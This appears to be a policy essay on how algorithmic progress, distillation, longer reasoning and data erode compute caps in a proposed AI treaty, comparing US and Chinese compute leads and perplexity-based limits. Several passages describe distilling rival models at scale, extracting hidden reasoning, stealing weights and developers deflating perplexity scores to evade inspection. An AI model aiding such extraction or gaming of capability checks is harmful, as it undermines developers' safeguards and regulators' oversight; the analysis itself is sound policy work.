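Effective compute after *t* years = physical compute × *g*^*t*

Suppose efficiency triples each year. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, will do the work of today's 10^26 FLOP run once 3^*t* reaches 100:

*t* = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

A quota on chips loosens in the same way. After two years at that rate, a country with 1 million H100e could do as much training as 9 million H100e can do today.

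### How fast does efficiency improve?

Three well-known estimates imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay about large language models, argues that their agreement is a coincidence. The first estimate implies a halving every eight months. The second, a 2025 guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about a fourfold gain a year, implies six months. The third, a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of about threefold a year, implies seven and a half. According to the essay, the first two, which concern training, are misleading. The third concerns the cost of running a model of a given quality, which has fallen mostly because developers distil small models from larger ones.

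MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls once some model has reached it. The paper groups models with similar scores on a broad set of tests and fits a line to each group's training compute over time. A weighted average of the lines gives a 60-fold improvement a year, while the median gives 16-fold. The paper's forecast for the next year is about 20-fold.

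| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed halves every | 10^24 FLOP matches today's 10^26 after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 1.1 years |

Commenters on the forum copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suggest that 60-fold is too high and threefold too low. The threefold figure comes from studies of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Those studies leave out distillation and everything else developers do to a model afterwards.

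The relevant rate depends on the treaty. A country trying to reproduce a dangerous ability that a rival's model already has would benefit from the faster, catch-up rate. But part of that rate comes from copying stronger models. If a ceiling stopped everyone from training stronger models, followers could still learn from those that existed when the treaty began, but they would have no new ones to copy, and efficiency would probably improve more slowly.

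Nobody is sure what the measured gains consist of. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some assumptions can shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Most of the improvement may come from better data, and much of the rest from a few innovations that save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by 50% for a run of 10^24 FLOP and by 90% for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Researchers studying the largest models would report a tenfold gain, but a developer under MIRI's ceiling would get only a twofold one. If many innovations are like this, a low ceiling would loosen more slowly than the table suggests.

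A low ceiling might also make such innovations harder to discover, since researchers would have to test them at large scale. Barnett's study of 36 improvements suggests that a ceiling would not stop the many ideas that need little compute. A limit on one country alone would do even less, because that country could copy what others had found. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing the model within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about it.

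AI itself may speed up the search for better methods. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and training under MIRI's ceiling would become a hundred times more efficient in 2.1 years instead of 4.2. This is only an illustration, because METR measured capability, not efficiency.

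### Distillation

Developers can also get around a limit on training by distilling a model that someone else has trained, which means sending it prompts and training another model on its answers. CNAS (2026) explains that this requires no access to the first model's weights and that developers can choose prompts that target particular skills. Companies often distil their own models. The dispute between the United States and China is about distilling other companies' models without permission.

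Copying another model saves compute because finding a good solution takes much more of it than imitating one. American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from the ones that work. A developer that copies the model gets the successful approaches without spending compute on the failed ones. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

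A training ceiling would hardly restrict a job of that size. Suppose each example had 5,000 tokens and the small model had 7 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total would be:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (800,000 × 5,000) ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP

One H100 could do that in five days, using about a sixtieth of the compute at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval.

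Matching a frontier model through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, takes a lot of data. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* covers Chinese work on military applications of distillation, so a limit on military-relevant compute would have to account for it.

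It is hard to tell how much those messages helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls most distillation fairly benign, since developers often use a strong model only to clean up data they already have. It judges that an earlier set of campaigns reported by Anthropic had a very mixed impact. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly wanted to avoid angering the White House, and he also thought that copying Claude could narrow the gap but never let ByteDance overtake it. If he is right about copying, distillation does more to undermine a fixed ratio of compute between states than a ceiling that applies to all of them.

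Compute limits also make distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, somewhat less useful. The Institute for Progress notes that a model learns less from a teacher much larger than itself. A country without the chips to train and run large models would therefore get less out of the answers it collected.

### Better data and longer thinking

Good training data can substitute for compute, and it gets cheaper with time. Leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and for training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on and a program scores. Sellers often offer the same material to other customers months later at a much lower price, according to ChinaTalk. A follower that waits can spend the savings on something else.

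Some data isn't for sale, and a robot developer might value data from a million hours of factory work more than another thousand H100s. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how Chinese manufacturers generate data by using AI in their factories. Open models have reduced the compute they need for this, so China can build up industrial data without the newest chips. The paper warns that successful controls on training compute may not prevent China from gaining an advantage in this area.

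Developers can also use more compute on each answer after training. Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before they reply. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens, and about 2 × 10^17 if it works on a hard problem for a million tokens. Five million such problems would use 10^24 FLOP, as much as the largest training run that MIRI's draft would allow, and none of it would count towards the training ceiling.

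The gain from reasoning models seems to have been large. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Because developers adopted both at about the same time, the index can't be used to separate the effect of longer thinking from that of better training.

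A country with ten times as many chips as its rival could run equally good models with ten times as much compute on each problem, unless the treaty also capped its total stock of chips.

### What is a compute lead worth?

The United States has far more AI compute than China, but its models are only months ahead. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap because American companies often use their best models in-house before releasing them.

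ChinaTalk bases its analysis on an estimate by the Institute for Progress that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

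80,000 Hours likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That figure follows if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings and is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The 6.5 months gained from distillation therefore equals two doublings, or a factor of four.

The institute's recommendations on AI policy give different figures. They put the United States' compute advantage at tenfold and its lead at about eight months, and cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add roughly seven more. That implies a lead of about 15 months from a smaller advantage in chips. Both sets of figures fit the gap that Epoch AI observed, but the difference between them shows how rough any conversion from chips to months is.

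If each doubling of compute adds the same amount to a lead, a leader can give up a large share of its compute and lose a smaller share of its lead. ChinaTalk uses this to argue that the United States could slow down on its own and probably stay ahead. The table applies the 3.25-month figure under two assumptions about distillation. In the third column, followers make up half of the lead that compute provides. In the last column, they always make up 6.5 months but cannot overtake the model they copy.

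| Compute the US gives up | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if it recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | none |
| 90% | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | none |

If the United States gave up half of its compute, it would lose a quarter to a half of its present lead. Dean and Larsen's proposed cap would make a larger cut, reducing capabilities research in their example from 66% of a company's compute to 15%. If only American companies complied, and losing research compute set them back at the same rate, they would fall back about seven months. That would use up the whole lead Epoch AI measured, or leave about two months if ChinaTalk is right about unreleased models.

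One objection is that Chinese developers make better use of their chips. In written testimony to a US congressional committee, Chan says efficiency is much more central to their research, largely out of necessity. For example, they have released models that store their parameters as very short numbers, which makes the models cheaper to run. ChinaTalk doubts that this changes the balance much, because richer companies can run more experiments and American developers can adopt Chinese innovations too. Those innovations help Chinese developers catch up only if they help them more than they help American developers.

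China could also concentrate its compute. In the scenario behind AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China holds 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20% of the world's total. The American project would then have at most twice as much compute as the Chinese one, a lead of about three months by the conversion above. The scenario gives China a larger share than more recent estimates do, but it shows that the gap between the top two projects can be much smaller than the gap between the two countries.

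A more fundamental problem is that the value of a month's lead may change. If AI takes over most AI research, a short lead could grow quickly, and losing a few months might matter far more than it does now. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could comfortably slow down, and none had a clear answer. Without one, an estimate of the months lost can't show whether the remaining lead is enough.

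American companies could also delay releasing new models instead of giving up compute. If they held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk points out that delaying releases doesn't slow progress inside the leading companies, where many of the dangers would first appear.

### Lowering the limit

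The simplest way to keep a cap from loosening is to lower it on a schedule. If efficiency triples each year, the parties could divide the cap by three each year to keep effective compute constant. MIRI's cap would fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 10^23 in 2.1 years and 10^22 in 4.2 years.

But verification would get harder each time the treaty lowered its ceiling. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, 16 H100s, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only six months to reach 10^23. A single H100 could perform 10^22 FLOP in less than ten months. A treaty that kept lowering its ceiling would eventually have to track individual chips. One that started at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have more time, since it could lower the ceiling for three and a half years before reaching 10^25.

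The parties would also have to agree on how fast to lower the ceiling. If they divided it by three each year but efficiency improved 16-fold each year, the limit would be 28 times too loose after two years. If they made the opposite mistake, it would be 28 times too tight, and companies would lose permission for work that was no more dangerous than before. Existing estimates of annual efficiency gains cover this range. A body of experts could adjust the ceiling as evidence came in, but every adjustment would reopen the bargaining.

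### Restricting research and guarding models

Governments could instead try to slow the improvements themselves. If restrictions on research halved the pace of efficiency gains, the 4.2 years in the first example would become 8.4. A cap on research compute would slow the gains somewhat, but stopping ideas that need only a few chips would mean policing what researchers think about and publish. If most of the gains come from better data, the restrictions would also have to cover the search for it.

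Neither remedy would help if a country could steal a finished model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, which fits on one disk. According to the Institute for Progress, well-resourced states can already steal weights, and AI companies cannot stop them. A thief would not have to train the model and would need only enough chips to run it.

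The institute wants the US government to build a highly secure data centre as a prototype. It cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small demonstration and $277–345 million for a larger facility, which is cheap compared with the billions a frontier data centre can cost. Such security would make a compute limit more meaningful, but it might conflict with inspections. Inspectors need access to models to re-run declared training, and each extra location that holds the weights gives a thief another target.

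Distillation is harder to prevent, because customers are supposed to see a model's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. The measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%.

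ChinaTalk notes that a copier can still learn from what remains visible. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer sees every action and can check whether the code works. A grey market in China also resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy. A treaty could require each government to stop its companies from copying, but China would have little reason to agree without something in return, such as licensed access to the models.

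### Limiting measured capability instead

If compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, governments could limit capability directly. Ordinary tests make poor limits because models improve until they score near the maximum. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% by answering correctly. Developers have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores, and a treaty based on the test could no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one.

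OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which has no such obvious ceiling, alongside other evaluations. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

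Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

Log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A score of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%.

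Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores eight days earlier. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he measured them on text from OpenAI's internal code. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
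| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit until they meet a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. But he did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

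A treaty limit on perplexity has two advantages over a limit on FLOP. Better algorithms and data lower perplexity, so the limit would not loosen as pretraining became more efficient. Developers can also measure perplexity during training and stop before they cross the limit. This partly answers MIRI's objection that nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. Perplexity is fairly predictable, although the abilities that come with it are not.

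The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so a perplexity limit set in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The published scores may also understate the change in perplexity, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period.

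In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could improve a model whose pretraining had reached the limit.

A developer under a limit would want its model to score worse than it should, and could easily lower the score, for instance by testing the model on unfamiliar text or submitting a weaker copy. Inspectors would have to choose the text themselves, confirm that they were testing the right model, and use the same test for every developer. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's, at 0.819, only because OpenAI shared its test text and both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft suggests measuring prediction per byte of text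 so that developers can split text differently and still compare scores. American and Chinese developers would still have to agree on how much of the text should be in each language.

Inspectors also can't run a capability test on a model they don't know exists. They would still need to count chips and watch large data centres to find the models that need testing. Compute above a threshold could therefore trigger an inspection, and inspectors would use perplexity and other tests to decide which models may go further. Some error in the threshold would be tolerable, since a slightly wrong figure would lead to too many or too few tests rather than a wrongly banned model.

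### Equal compute, unequal capability

A ratio between states has the same problem as a ceiling. If two countries have quotas *C*₁ and *C*₂ and their algorithms have efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, the ratio of their effective compute is:

(*C*₁ ÷ *C*₂) × (*A*₁ ÷ *A*₂)

Suppose the United States and China agreed to hold 5 million H100e each, but American algorithms were seven months ahead. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the United States would have 1.9 times as much effective compute as China. Under a five-to-three ratio, like the one the naval powers chose in 1922, the party with the smaller quota could make up the difference by being about five and a half months ahead in efficiency. Tonnage was also an imperfect measure of a battleship's strength, but no navy could triple the strength of its existing ships in a year.

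Such advantages may not last, because ideas spread and followers can distil the leader's models. If both countries had equal compute and copied each other freely, their capabilities would probably converge. If only one could copy, or if one had much better industrial data, a difference would remain that counting chips would not reveal. French officials made a similar argument in the 1920s, insisting that Germany's "war potential" made it stronger than the size of its army suggested.

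Negotiators could try to correct for this by setting quotas in effective compute, so that a country with better algorithms would get fewer chips. But each government would then have to reveal how efficient its companies' methods were, which is one of those companies' most valuable secrets. If a company found a way to train models with half the compute, reporting it would reduce its country's chip quota, so the company would have a strong reason to hide it.
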